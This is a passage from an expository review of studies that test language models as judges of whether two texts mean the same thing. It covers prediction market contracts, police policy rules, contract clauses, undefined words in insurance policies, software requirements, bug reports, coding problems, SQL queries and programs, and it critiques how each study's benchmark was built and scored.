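A gap of 3 cents would then mean at least a 3% chance of different payouts. But prices also differ for reasons unrelated to the text. *Digital Asset Brief 4*, from Dune, which sells blockchain data, reports that contracts on Spain winning the 2026 World Cup averaged 1.21 percentage points higher on Kalshi than on Polymarket over 200 days. There is little room for interpretation about who wins a World Cup, so the gap probably came from differences in the platforms' costs and customers.

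Gebele and Matthes likewise attribute their 2% to 4% gaps to the difficulty of trading across platforms. Some of the gap could instead come from rule differences that their prompt told the model to ignore, and prices alone can't separate the two explanations. An edge case with a 1% chance of occurring shifts the fair price by at most 1 cent, which would be too small to detect in gaps of this size.

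Equal prices are even weaker evidence that two contracts match, since unrelated contracts can both trade at 30 cents. Prices can still help choose which matches to recheck. If a contract judged narrower consistently costs more than the broader one, or two contracts judged equivalent stay 10 cents apart, someone should reread both sets of rules.

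## Contract clauses and policy rules

Unlike prediction markets, contracts and workplace rules rarely get an official ruling. Most clauses never reach a court, and two contradictory rules can stay in a manual for years before somebody has to follow both. Researchers who test models on these texts therefore rely on labels from people or other models.

### Sorting police rules

*Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system that looks for related rules in a police department's manuals. One US department is piloting it on about 84 documents, which the system splits into nearly 20,000 passages. The system gives each pair of passages one of four labels.

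| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Nobody can satisfy both rules | Two hours of refresher training a year / four hours |
| Redundancy | Deleting one rule would lose nothing | Two units' manuals both require notice to the commander before a sensitive case reopens |
| Similarity | Compatible rules on one subject, each adding something | Keep information secret unless duty requires otherwise / never release confidential information |
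| Different | Neither rule bears on the other | A rule about being armed / a minimum age of 14 |

Redundancy is close to operational equivalence. Conflict covers more than its definition suggests. One example in the system's instructions pairs a report due within 4 hours with the same report due within 24 hours. An officer who files within 4 hours satisfies both rules, so they are subset-related. Labeling them a conflict still makes sense for a police department, because somebody has to decide which deadline applies. But the conflict scores therefore partly measure how well models notice that one rule is stricter than another.

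The test set has 302 pairs of real rules: 26 conflicts, 57 redundant pairs, 44 similar pairs and 175 different ones. Baker and colleagues compared two versions of their system. Retrieve-Judge uses embeddings to find each passage's nearest neighbours, and a model then labels each pair. In Screen-Confirm, which uses no embeddings, a cheap model compares every section of one document with a list of the requirements in another, and a stronger model checks whatever the cheap one flags.

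The table shows recall, the percentage of pairs with each label that a system labelled correctly.

| System | Conflict | Redundancy | Similarity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Given the pair* | | | | |
| Retrieve-Judge | 73 | 79 | 43 | 65 |
| Screen-Confirm | 88 | 84 | 68 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a four-line prompt | 88 | 95 | 45 | 76 |
| DeBERTa, a small entailment model | 65 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
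| *Has to find the pair* | | | | |
| Retrieve-Judge | 42 | 67 | 21 | 46 |
| Screen-Confirm | 62 | 56 | 27 | 47 |

Llama's 95% on redundancy is less impressive than it looks, because 33 of the 57 redundant pairs are identical character for character. If Llama got all of those right, it recognised 21 of the 24 pairs whose text differs, or 88%.

DeBERTa's score of zero is not evidence against using entailment to find redundant rules. Baker and colleagues define redundancy as entailment in both directions, but instead of testing each direction, they gave DeBERTa both rules together and had it select the best-fitting of four descriptions.

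### Why the search misses conflicts

The embedding search placed one passage among the ten nearest to the other for 85% of the redundant pairs but only 57% of the conflicting pairs. The second figure is based on just 14 pairs.

An embedding represents what a passage is about overall, but a conflict can depend on a single detail. One rule in the test set forbids narcotics officers to wear their uniform off duty, and another requires officers to wear it on extra-duty jobs. The rules conflict, but neither passage is among the other's 20 nearest neighbours, and many passages that only discuss similar topics rank higher. The passages are also about 600 tokens long, so the relevant rule often appears among unrelated requirements that shift the embedding toward other topics.

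Keyword search did about as badly as embeddings, and overall recall varied by only about 12 percentage points across eight judge models. The true gap is probably wider, because a program assembled the test pairs by looking for shared terms, which left out conflicts between rules that have no words in common. Embedding search worked much better on prediction markets, where equivalent questions tend to name the same people and events.

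Screen-Confirm correctly labelled 60 of the 127 related pairs. Of the rest, 7 never reached a model, the cheaper model dropped 31, and the stronger one mislabelled 29. An early version lost 67 pairs before they reached a model, because of faults such as parts of a split file overwriting one another.

### What the recall figures leave out

A system can reach high recall by flagging too much. Given the pairs, Screen-Confirm flagged 57 as conflicts and was right about 23, a precision of 40%. Baker and colleagues calculate that precision would fall to about 6% if conflicts were ten times rarer than in the test set. A reviewer would then read about 16 flags for every real conflict. They accept this because a reviewer can dismiss a false flag quickly but never sees a conflict that the system missed. Even so, a system that finds 62% of conflicts can report none in a manual that contains some.

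The labels are another weak point. Claude Haiku extracted the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the pairs, and a Claude Opus model challenged the labels. People checked only the disputed ones, so any wrong label that Claude Opus didn't dispute is still in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol also did best of the eight models tried as Retrieve-Judge's judge, as one would expect of a model marked partly against its own labels. Baker and colleagues adjusted Retrieve-Judge on the same 302 pairs they used to report its results, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new pairs.

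Recall of conflicts dropped from 88% to 42% when the newer Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the model that makes Screen-Confirm's final check. The instructions had been tuned for the older model, which may explain the whole drop. Another possibility, which was not tested, is that Opus applied the definition of conflict more literally and did not count a 4-hour deadline and a 24-hour deadline as conflicting, because an officer can meet both.

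### Contradictions planted in contracts

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, tested whether models notice flaws in contracts. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash alter real US commercial contracts and confidentiality agreements, which gave them over 7,500 altered contracts with nearly 24,000 changes of five kinds:

- **Ambiguity:** "shall deliver" becomes "shall make every effort to deliver".
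- **Omission:** a protection or a necessary term disappears.
- **Misaligned terminology:** the contract uses a term in a sense that doesn't match its definition.
- **Structural flaw:** a required disclosure moves to an unrelated section.
- **Inconsistency:** one section allows 45 days for payment, and another charges late fees after 30.

Each kind comes in two versions, one that contradicts another part of the contract and one that contradicts the law.

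In the simplest test, a model read one contract, either an original or an altered copy, and said whether it contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged at least 90% of the altered commercial contracts for every kind of change, but this is less impressive given how many originals it also flagged. The table shows that number for commercial contracts with an added internal inconsistency, calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.

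| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 83% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged the altered contracts more often than the originals. Real contracts contain mistakes, so some flags on the originals may be correct. But the altered copies should contain most of the same mistakes plus the planted ones, so existing mistakes can't explain why three models flagged the originals more often. The two sets of files probably differ in some other way that influenced the models, such as length or formatting. Either way, these results are weak evidence of whether the models noticed the changes.

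The results for confidentiality agreements are more informative, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It flagged about 60% of the originals, 94% of the copies whose structure contradicted another part of the text, and 89% of those with an internal inconsistency, but only 63% of those with an omission that broke the law. A model can find a contradiction by reading the contract, but it has to know the law to notice that a required sentence is missing.

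#### Doubtful changes

Before the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each planted change and discarded any that did not create a clear contradiction. It was instructed to answer "no" when in doubt or when spotting the contradiction would take legal expertise. This filter removed the subtle changes, the ones careful lawyers argue about, so recall is likely to be lower on real contracts than on the benchmark.

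One legal expert confirmed that the categories of change were realistic. Three researchers in language processing later confirmed 98.6% of the changes they reviewed. This supports the labels on the changes that passed the filter but doesn't show what the filter removed.

#### Explaining the legal effect

The models also had to quote each flawed passage and explain what was wrong with it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the explanations from 0 to 5. Clarity averaged around 4, but accuracy ranged from about 2 to 3 and completeness from 1.4 to 2.6. When a change broke a law, even the best model named the correct law less than 14% of the time. Some answers may have been wrongly marked incorrect, since a clause can break several laws and the answer key lists only the one Gemini's edit was meant to break. All four models are well behind today's best, and nobody appears to have published results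 for newer models on this benchmark.

### Comparing a contract with its template

Checking a contract for contradictions can't reveal every change that matters. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contract's fee. A contract without such a waiver can be consistent and legal, so the omission shows up only when the contract is compared with a template that includes one.

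Companies often negotiate changes to a standard template, such as one that requires a supplier to report every data breach within 48 hours. A language model judge can compare the negotiated version with the template by testing whether each entails the other.

| The contract requires the supplier to report | Does the contract guarantee what the template requires? | Does the template guarantee what the contract requires? | What happened |
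|---|---|---|---|
| all data breaches in 48 hours or less | Yes | Yes | Only the wording changed |
| every breach within 24 hours | Yes | No | The contract demands more |
| every breach within 72 hours | No | Yes | The contract demands less |
| breaches of payment data within 24 hours | No | No | It demands more in one respect and less in another |

Testing whether the contract guarantees each template requirement shows what the customer lost in negotiation, and testing whether the template guarantees each contract requirement shows what somebody added. A system that ran only the first test would treat the 24-hour rule as a match, although the difference would matter to the supplier. The two middle contracts are subset-related to the template.

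Narendra, Shetty and Ratnaparkhi (2024), in *Enhancing Contract Negotiations with LLM-Based Legal Document Comparison*, built a system at JPMorgan Chase to compare contracts with templates. They worked with 25 contracts between the bank and its suppliers. GPT-4 split each template clause into separate points. For each point, the system retrieved the relevant parts of the contract and checked whether they covered that point. It then looked for anything in the contract clause that was not in the template.

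The bank's annotators, who had experience with legal documents but were not lawyers, judged 96.46% of GPT-4's classifications correct. If errors are independent, GPT-4 has about a 70% chance of classifying every point correctly in a clause with ten points (0.9646¹⁰). The paper doesn't report false matches and missed matches separately, although a false match, which hides a change, matters far more to a negotiator than a missed match, which raises a false alarm.

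"Covered" is also a looser test than entailment. Narendra and colleagues count a point as covered if the contract either entails it or contradicts it, so a contract that allows 72 hours would cover the template's 48-hour rule. Their system returns an explanation with each answer, and a lawyer who reads it may spot the contradiction, but a program that uses only the label would miss it.

Narendra and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on ContractNLI, a public collection of confidentiality agreements in which people have marked whether each agreement entails, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement. GPT-4's F1 was 0.91 for entailment and 0.70 for contradiction. But they left out the statements that an agreement doesn't mention. Those are the closest equivalent to a missing waiver, so the ContractNLI results don't show how well GPT-4 detects missing waivers.

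### When the change is in another clause

Two clauses can match word for word and still impose different duties, because the meaning of a clause often depends on definitions elsewhere in the contract. In one CLAUSE example, the original contract defines an affiliate by ownership of at least 51% of the voting shares, while the altered version also counts any company in a strategic partnership with either party. If both contracts required a supplier to compensate the customer "and its Affiliates" for certain losses, the supplier in the altered contract would also have to compensate the customer's strategic partners. A model that sees only the compensation clauses would call them the same, and it would make the same mistake with every other pair of matching clauses that use the term.

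Narendra and colleagues deal with part of this problem by also giving the model any sections that a retrieved passage refers to. If a clause mentions "the limits in section 9", the model gets section 9 too. Defined terms are harder to catch because they usually appear as capitalised words with no section number. A system could look up each capitalised term in both contracts and compare the definitions before comparing the clauses.

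Amendments raise the same difficulty. Five of the 25 contracts had amendments, which GPT-4 had to merge into the original text before the comparison. If it put a change in the wrong place, the system would compare the template with terms the parties had not agreed to.

Giving the judge more context doesn't always help, though. When Baker and colleagues let a model fetch the text around each police rule, it corrected 24 labels but made 24 correct ones wrong. In some of the new errors, irrelevant neighbouring rules led the model to report conflicts that didn't exist. Looking up specific definitions should cause fewer errors than adding nearby text, but they did not test this.

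### Words that nobody defined

Many disputes depend on the meaning of a word that the contract doesn't define. US courts often ask how ordinary English speakers would understand the word, and some judges and scholars have proposed asking a language model the same question.

Purushothama and colleagues tested the idea by asking 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of their 138 insurance scenarios. An earlier study had put the same question to more than 1,300 people, collecting about 30 answers per scenario. The researchers worded the question nine ways for the models but kept the facts and the policy the same, so a consistent model would reach the same conclusion every time. Some wordings only reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or listed the two answers as options. Others asked whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

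Models gave the same answer under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Six models, mostly small ones, gave the same answer to at least 92% of the scenarios under the plainest wording, so their answers barely depended on the scenario. GPT-4 was the most consistent across wordings, but it was unanimous on just five scenarios. The published counts imply that two of the nine wordings, picked at random, led GPT-4 to opposite conclusions about 31% of the time.

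A few of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is *not* covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous only a third of the time.

Under the plainest wording, GPT-4's answers predicted the majority human view in 83% of the scenarios. This figure is optimistic because the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for GPT-4's probabilities. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. In one scenario, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint through the floor, and the policy covers damage from a sudden flow of *water*. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

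Most of the models were openly available and had little training beyond the basics, because the researchers wanted to test the claim that training on vast amounts of text is enough. Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5, when allowed to reason before answering, was fairly robust to rewording but still diverged from people's judgments. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tested three frontier models on legal problems rewritten in everyday or distressed language. The effect varied by model, and at least one was almost completely robust.

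### The case for asking a model

The best-known judicial advocate is Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and described the experiment in a separate opinion.

Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, sets out the case for judges using language models to find the ordinary meaning of words. Models learn from ordinary writing of every kind, so their answers should reflect ordinary usage. They take context into account, and anyone can consult them cheaply, whereas no judge has time to survey the public for each case. A judge who uses a model can also publish the questions and answers, while judges who rely on dictionaries rarely explain why they chose one definition over another.

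Newsom acknowledged that models can invent things and may neglect the speech of people who write little online. Asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described the sled but not the knitted cap that the word means in some regions. Newsom also acknowledged that lawyers might try different prompts until they got the answer they wanted. He suggested questioning several models and comparing their replies. In a later case, he described models as an aid alongside dictionaries and other tools.

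Scholars' arguments for using models start from the weaknesses of human readers. *Generative Interpretation* (2023), by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, points to judges' false consensus bias, the tendency to assume that other people share their views. A survey would correct for this but takes time and money, and a model might be a cheaper substitute. On this view, a model only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) goes further, arguing that models may understand lay reasoning better than a judge with an elite legal education. Its evidence concerns negligence, not the meaning of words. When judging whether somebody had been careless, models, like human subjects, gave more weight to what other people normally do than to economic efficiency.

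Purushothama and colleagues report that the legal scholar Eric Martínez compared GPT-4 with laypeople on words from real court cases. GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues find these results compatible with their own but consider an error rate of about one in five too high for a court.

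The two sides are largely using different standards. Martínez's comparison with courts is the relevant one if the alternative is a judge relying on intuition. But Martínez asked only yes-or-no questions, the format that gave the steadiest answers in the other study. A litigant who can choose the wording could get less reliable results.

When a model compares two clauses, consistency matters more than agreement with the public. A model that reads "accessory" more broadly than most people do can still compare two insurance clauses correctly if it reads both equally broadly. Sensitivity to phrasing is a worse problem, because equivalent clauses are different phrasings of one rule. If the model applies each clause to the same case and reaches different verdicts, the cause may be the model rather than the contracts. Asking about each clause in several wordings would show how much of the difference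 is noise, much as repeated prompts did in *JudgeSense*.

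## Software requirements and task descriptions

A software requirement specifies what a system must do. Its cases are the programs someone could build and the situations those programs could run in. Teams compare requirements to remove duplicates from long documents, or to check that a supplier's version matches the customer's.

Suppose two documents describe the same electric heater:

- **Long version:** "The heater shall switch off when the sensor reads more than the limit set by the user, in degrees Celsius. The limit is 25 until the user changes it. If the sensor fails, the heater shall switch off."
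- **Short version:** "The heater shall switch off when the sensor reads more than the limit set by the user."

The short version lacks a unit, a default value and an error condition, so a programmer working from it has to supply them. The table shows what can happen if the programmer assumes Fahrenheit, treats an unset limit as no limit, and switches the heater off only in response to a reading.

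| Case | Heater built to the long version | One heater built to the short version |
|---|---|---|
| User enters 25, room at 30 °C | Off | Off |
| User enters 25, room at 18 °C | Heats | Off, because 18 °C is 64 °F |
| User never sets a limit, room at 40 °C | Off | Heats |
| Sensor fails | Off | Heats |

Both heaters meet the short version, but only one meets the long version. Any heater that meets the long version also meets the short one, so the two are subset-related, and calling them the same would be a false match. The difference is easy to miss because everything in the short version is correct.

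### Direct evidence on requirement pairs

Nobody appears to have published a large test of how well current models judge whether two requirements are equivalent. Darif, Niu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models*. They took 115 requirements for three driver-assistance systems, ranked the possible pairs by embedding similarity, and labelled 813 of the most similar. Each pair got one of five types of dependency or "no dependency". The type closest to equivalence, "is similar", means that one requirement repeats all or part of the other.

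Only seven of the 813 pairs had the label "is similar". Without examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 found none of the three in the headlight system. This result means little, since a model that finds half of all such pairs would miss all three one time in eight. Darif and colleagues then improved the overall results by adding examples to the prompt. But they chose the settings using 100 pairs, none of which were labelled "is similar", so they could not tune for duplicates.

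The labels are also uncertain, since the two annotators agreed at a kappa of only 0.43 before discussion. The definition of similarity also includes pairs that only partly overlap. For example, the paper counts a requirement to authenticate updates as similar to a requirement to check where an update came from. Authenticating an update usually includes checking that nobody has altered it, so a car that checked only the sender would meet the second requirement and arguably fail the first.

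Earlier research on duplicates used even less suitable data. *PassionNet* (Saleem, Asim and Dengel, 2024) tested hundreds of systems on six public datasets, two of them for duplicate requirements. Those two contain programming questions from Stack Overflow and bug reports from Mozilla rather than requirements, and each has 90 duplicates among thousands of pairs. On the Stack Overflow questions, all eight language models, which are now old, scored below 0.55 on F1, while a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.557.

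Saleem and colleagues also give a doubtful example of a duplicate. They pair "The system shall be able to process payments" with "The software must support online payment transactions", but a card terminal on a shop counter would satisfy only the first.

*A transfer learning approach for automatic conflicts detection* (2025) gives a better definition, calling two requirements redundant if implementing either one satisfies the other, which amounts to operational equivalence. Some prompts offer no suitable label for such a pair. In *Towards Energy-aware Requirements Dependency Classification* (2026), the model must choose between "conflict" and "neutral", but duplicates fit neither label because "neutral" means that the requirements describe different, unrelated or independent behaviour.

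Other studies use models to judge requirements without testing whether the models recognise equivalence. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes models that grade requirements one at a time on qualities such as completeness. In *Agent4RE* (2026), a model grades a whole requirements document from 1 to 4 by comparing it with a reference. In *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a model does judge equivalence, deciding whether two criteria for grading answers express the same requirement. However, the same model had generated the criteria, and nobody independently checked its verdicts.

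Tests on bug reports, coding problems and faulty requirements provide partial evidence. They measure how well models apply a practical definition of sameness when true matches are rare, and how often models overlook unclear wording. They can't supply an error rate for requirement pairs, because none of them involves comparing two requirements for a system that hasn't been built yet.

### Two reports of the same bug

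The most accurate judge of this kind is part of a benchmark for coding agents. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search 20 software projects for bugs, then checked how many of the reported bugs the maintainers had later fixed. Two reports of the same bug can be worded very differently, so Gemini 3.5 Flash compared them. It used a description, a code snippet and line numbers for each bug to judge whether fixing the underlying cause of either one would also fix the other.

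The researchers tested the judge on 307 bug reports from three projects. These form 17,177 pairs within the same project, of which 67 were true matches. In the first run, the judge found 66 of the 67 matches and made one false match, so precision and recall were both 98.5%. Over five runs, precision averaged 98.8% and recall 97.6%.

Only one pair in 256 matched, so such high precision required a false-positive rate of about 0.006%, or one error among 17,110 non-matching pairs. Most of those pairs were easy to rule out, though. A filter that compared line numbers, words and embeddings could discard all but 469 pairs without losing a match. Among the 402 non-matching pairs that passed the filter, the false-positive rate was still only 0.25%.

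The answer key lists 67 matches that experts had validated. Paina and colleagues don't explain how the experts found them, or whether anyone read the other 17,110 pairs. If the experts only confirmed matches that somebody had proposed, the key could omit some true matches, and the judge's real recall would be lower. With so few matches, the result is also compatible with a true recall of 92%. However, all the errors were on three pairs whose right answer the researchers thought was debatable.

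In a separate check, Claude Opus 5, which had access to the full code, agreed with the judge on 98.9% of 452 pairs from another project. A person reviewed the five disagreements and sided with the judge each time. This check would not have caught errors that both models made.

The word "either" in the question put to the judge can mean "at least one" or "each". Suppose one report describes a crash on any empty file, and another describes a crash on an empty PDF. Fixing the first bug fixes the second, but a fix for PDFs alone leaves the first in place, so the pair matches only if "either" means "at least one". Under that reading, a broad bug can match two narrow ones that don't match each other. Paina and colleagues acknowledge that chains of matches can fail in this way, so they scored the judge on individual pairs. But when they combined the findings of ten runs, they merged all findings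 linked by a chain of matches, which reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472. Some of those merged findings may contain several bugs.

Bug reports can also be compared through code, since two reports that point to the same lines probably describe the same problem. Requirements for an unbuilt system have no code to point to, so the corresponding question is whether any program that satisfies one requirement must satisfy the other. Nobody appears to have tested this on a comparable number of pairs.

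### Duplicate coding problems

Coding problems are closer to requirements, because each one describes a program to be written. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for problems that duplicate those in two coding benchmarks. A model trained on reworded test problems may score higher than its general ability warrants.

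They used embeddings to find the training items closest to each test problem, then had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether a sample of these pairs were duplicates. Almost none of the least similar pairs in the sample were duplicates. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, where the maximum is 1, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

Only 28.4% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, had a duplicate as their nearest neighbour, but 75.9% had one among the top 100 matches from each training dataset. Checking only the nearest neighbour would therefore find no duplicate for nearly two-thirds of the problems that had one.

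These rates depend on the judge, whose verdicts the researchers compared with their own labels on 190 items. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they labeled equivalent and at most 5.5% of those they labeled different. It was less reliable on subsets, where one problem is a special case of the other. It missed 30.4% of these among the CodeForces problems and 16.5% in the other benchmark, MBPP, which consists of short Python exercises.

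Spiesberger and colleagues count subsets as duplicates because a model that has learned to solve a general problem can also solve the special case. That is sensible for studying training data, but it is the wrong standard for comparing specifications. "Sort the list in whichever order the user chooses" is more general than "sort the list in ascending order", and a customer who asked for the first would reject a program that did only the second. If the standard is operational equivalence, the judge wrongly matched about 70% of the CodeForces subsets and 83% of the MBPP ones.

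The 5.5% ceiling on false positives is also much higher than the 0.25% in the bug test. The researchers' broader definition of a duplicate may explain part of the gap between the two judges, and so may the code locations in the bug reports. If one shortlisted pair in a hundred were a true duplicate, a judge with 96% recall and a 5.5% false-positive rate would be right about only 15% of the pairs it flagged. The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck the pairs that the first judge flagged.

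A model that is given two statements to compare also avoids the errors it could make in finding them. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, asked 14 open models to extract all overlapping and conflicting statements from two full texts, such as news stories or peer reviews. The best model's F1 was 0.61 for overlaps and 0.49 for conflicts. Even small models did much better when they only had to label a given pair, as models had on police rules. A tool that removes duplicates from a requirements document has to find the pairs as well as label them.

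### How a missed ambiguity becomes a false match

Language models often respond to an ambiguous request by choosing one reading without mentioning the others, as Saparina and Lapata (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. In one of their examples, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers.

Suppose a second task description asks for "films with a 20M budget that are either horror films or thrillers". A judge that silently applies the budget to both genres in the first description will say the two mean the same thing. A programmer who applies it only to thrillers will write a program that also lists a horror film made for 5 million. The judge's verdict is a false match because it holds for only one of the two readings.

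*Two Truths and A Lie* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models notice such problems in requirements. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 a project description and 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. The model checked each requirement for faults such as ambiguity and missing information, and repeated the task 100 times. Three evaluators from the team had marked the faults independently and then agreed on an answer key.

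In a typical run, the model found a third of the faults and wrongly flagged 11% of the checks that had no fault. Slightly more than half of its flags were wrong. The table shows medians, with the range over the 100 runs in brackets where the paper reports one. The fault counts are calculated from the reported rates.

| Fault | Number in the key | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 30 | 67% (50–87%) | 11% (8–21%) |
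| Ambiguous | 4 | 50% | 33% (11–78%) |
| Incomplete | 2 | 50% (0–100%) | 9% |
| Incorrect | 9 | 89% (89–100%) | 0% |
| Unnecessary | 1 | 100% (every run) | 17% |

The variation between runs matters as much as the medians, since one run found 13% of all faults and another found half. In the worst run for ambiguity, the model called seven of the nine clear requirements ambiguous. Because only four requirements were ambiguous and two were incomplete, the rates for those faults could easily differ on another project.

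The paper's abstract reports a 47% detection rate for the best Anthropic model, but in the results that figure is for GPT-5, which also raised false alarms on 24% of the fault-free checks. The later GPT-5.5 found only 30% of the faults. Better results are probably possible, because newer Claude models have since come out and the prompt explained each type of fault only briefly. Written criteria made a large difference when Byun and colleagues had a model compare biological hypotheses.

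A judge that misses 50% of ambiguities in single texts may falsely match fewer than half of ambiguous pairs, because comparing two texts can reveal a gap that is hard to see in one. For example, a judge that reads both heater requirements sees "degrees Celsius" in one and no unit in the other. The greater danger is a pair in which both texts leave out the unit. The judge correctly finds no difference, but two teams can still build incompatible heaters.

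Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to list the possible readings of a request, with an answer for each. They rewarded it for covering all the valid answers to an ambiguous request and penalised it for inventing extra readings of a clear one. The model covered more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with. A model that judges whether two requirements mean the same thing could likewise list the readings of each before comparing them, and return "unclear" when the verdict depends on the reading.

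### Comparing formal versions under written rules

Translating requirements into a formal language removes some ambiguity, but someone still has to check that two formal versions mean the same thing. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) worked with three descriptions of robots working alongside people, and used language models as judges both before and after translation.

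Gemini 3.1 Pro first extracted 55 requirements in plain English, and a judge compared them with 71 that the researchers had written by hand. The judge rated 24 of the 55 as matches, 21 as partial matches and 10 as non-matches. A partial match has a similar intent but a different scope, as the two heater requirements would. The paper's headline figure of 81.8% includes partial matches, and the figure without them is 43.6%.

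In a separate test, the model translated handwritten requirements into 72 queries for UPPAAL, a program that can estimate the probability of an event in a simulated system. Twenty-five were identical to the researchers' own queries, and three failed to compile. A judge compared the other 44 with the researchers' versions, using written rules for equivalence. For example, the order of conditions joined by "and" does not matter, and the distance from the robot to the person equals the distance from the person to the robot. The judge had to reject a query that confused "this can happen" with "this always holds". It accepted 31 of the 44, raising measured accuracy from 34.7% to 77.8%.

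Tagliaferro and colleagues describe some of the rewrites as valid, but they report no human check of the judge's 44 verdicts. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro for all their experiments, so the judge was apparently the same model that wrote the queries.

One of the rules is also looser than operational equivalence because it requires the judge to tolerate minor variations in time limits, which are part of a query's meaning. The probability that a robot reaches a person within 60 seconds generally differs from the probability that it does so within 65.

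Most of the improvement came from a single scenario. The judge accepted all 25 differently worded queries about a factory, but only 6 of the 19 about the other two settings. Many of the factory queries checked that the robot had completed an action, where the researchers' versions checked its position. Both conditions are usually met together, but a robot might reach the right position some time before the system records the action as complete, and a time limit could fall between the two events. If all 25 acceptances were wrong, the accuracy would be 43%. Two engineers who know UPPAAL could determine whether the judge was right by labelling the 44 pairs independently.

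## Programs and database queries

A program is a specification that a computer can carry out. Two programs are operationally equivalent if they return the same result for every valid input. One valid input that gives different results proves they are not equivalent, and anyone can confirm this by running both programs on it.

Two programs can give the same results on every tested input and still not be equivalent. Suppose one program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and another also applies the rule that century years count only if they are divisible by 400. A tester who tried all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 would find no difference, but the programs give different results for 2100. A random sample of inputs can easily miss such an exception, which may be the case that matters. No general method can determine equivalence for every pair of programs, although proofs can for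 some.

### Two queries and a missing value

A database query is a short program that retrieves data from tables. In SQL, the standard query language, NULL marks a missing value. Mang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs*, give two queries that GPT-5 wrongly judged equivalent:

- **All rows:** `SELECT * FROM v WHERE TRUE`
- **Comparison:** `SELECT * FROM v WHERE v.c >= v.c OR v.c < v.c`

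The comparison query leaves out rows where the compared value is missing, even though every number is at least as large as itself. A condition in SQL can be true, false or unknown, and a query keeps only the rows whose condition is true. Comparing a missing value with anything, even itself, gives "unknown", and "unknown or unknown" is still unknown.

| Value in column c | c >= c | c < c | Whole condition | All-rows query | Comparison query |
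|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | true | false | true | returns the row | returns the row |
| 0 | true | false | true | returns the row | returns the row |
| NULL | unknown | unknown | unknown | returns the row | leaves it out |

Test data with no missing values would never reveal a difference between these queries. If the database forbids missing values in column c, the queries are equivalent. As in the example of the shop that takes returns only over the counter, equivalence depends on which cases can arise.

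### Accuracy without running the code

*EquiBench* tested whether 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 could tell if two programs were equivalent by reading them. It has 2,400 pairs in six categories, and half the pairs in each category are equivalent, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of pairs.

Three of the categories consist of Python solutions to programming-contest problems, with different algorithms, renamed variables or both. A fourth contains C programs from which a tool had removed either useless code or code the program needed. The fifth contains programs for graphics chips (GPUs), reorganised to run faster, and the sixth contains short programs in assembly, a language close to machine instructions. o3-mini scored 88.2% when only the variable names had changed, but 59.0% on the GPU programs. Giving four models worked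 examples, instructions to reason step by step, or both changed none of their scores by more than 2.5 points.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how strongly many models favour one answer, so the table gives the percentage of correct verdicts separately for equivalent and different pairs.

| Model | GPU, equivalent | GPU, different | Assembly, equivalent | Assembly, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27.5 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 99.5 |
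| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0 | 94.0 | 57.5 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5 | 62.0 | 49.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 99.0 | 68.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 97.5 | 1.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4o judged nearly every pair of GPU programs to be non-equivalent and recognised none of the 200 equivalent pairs. Its accuracy of 49.5% was therefore the result of giving nearly the same answer every time rather than guessing at random.

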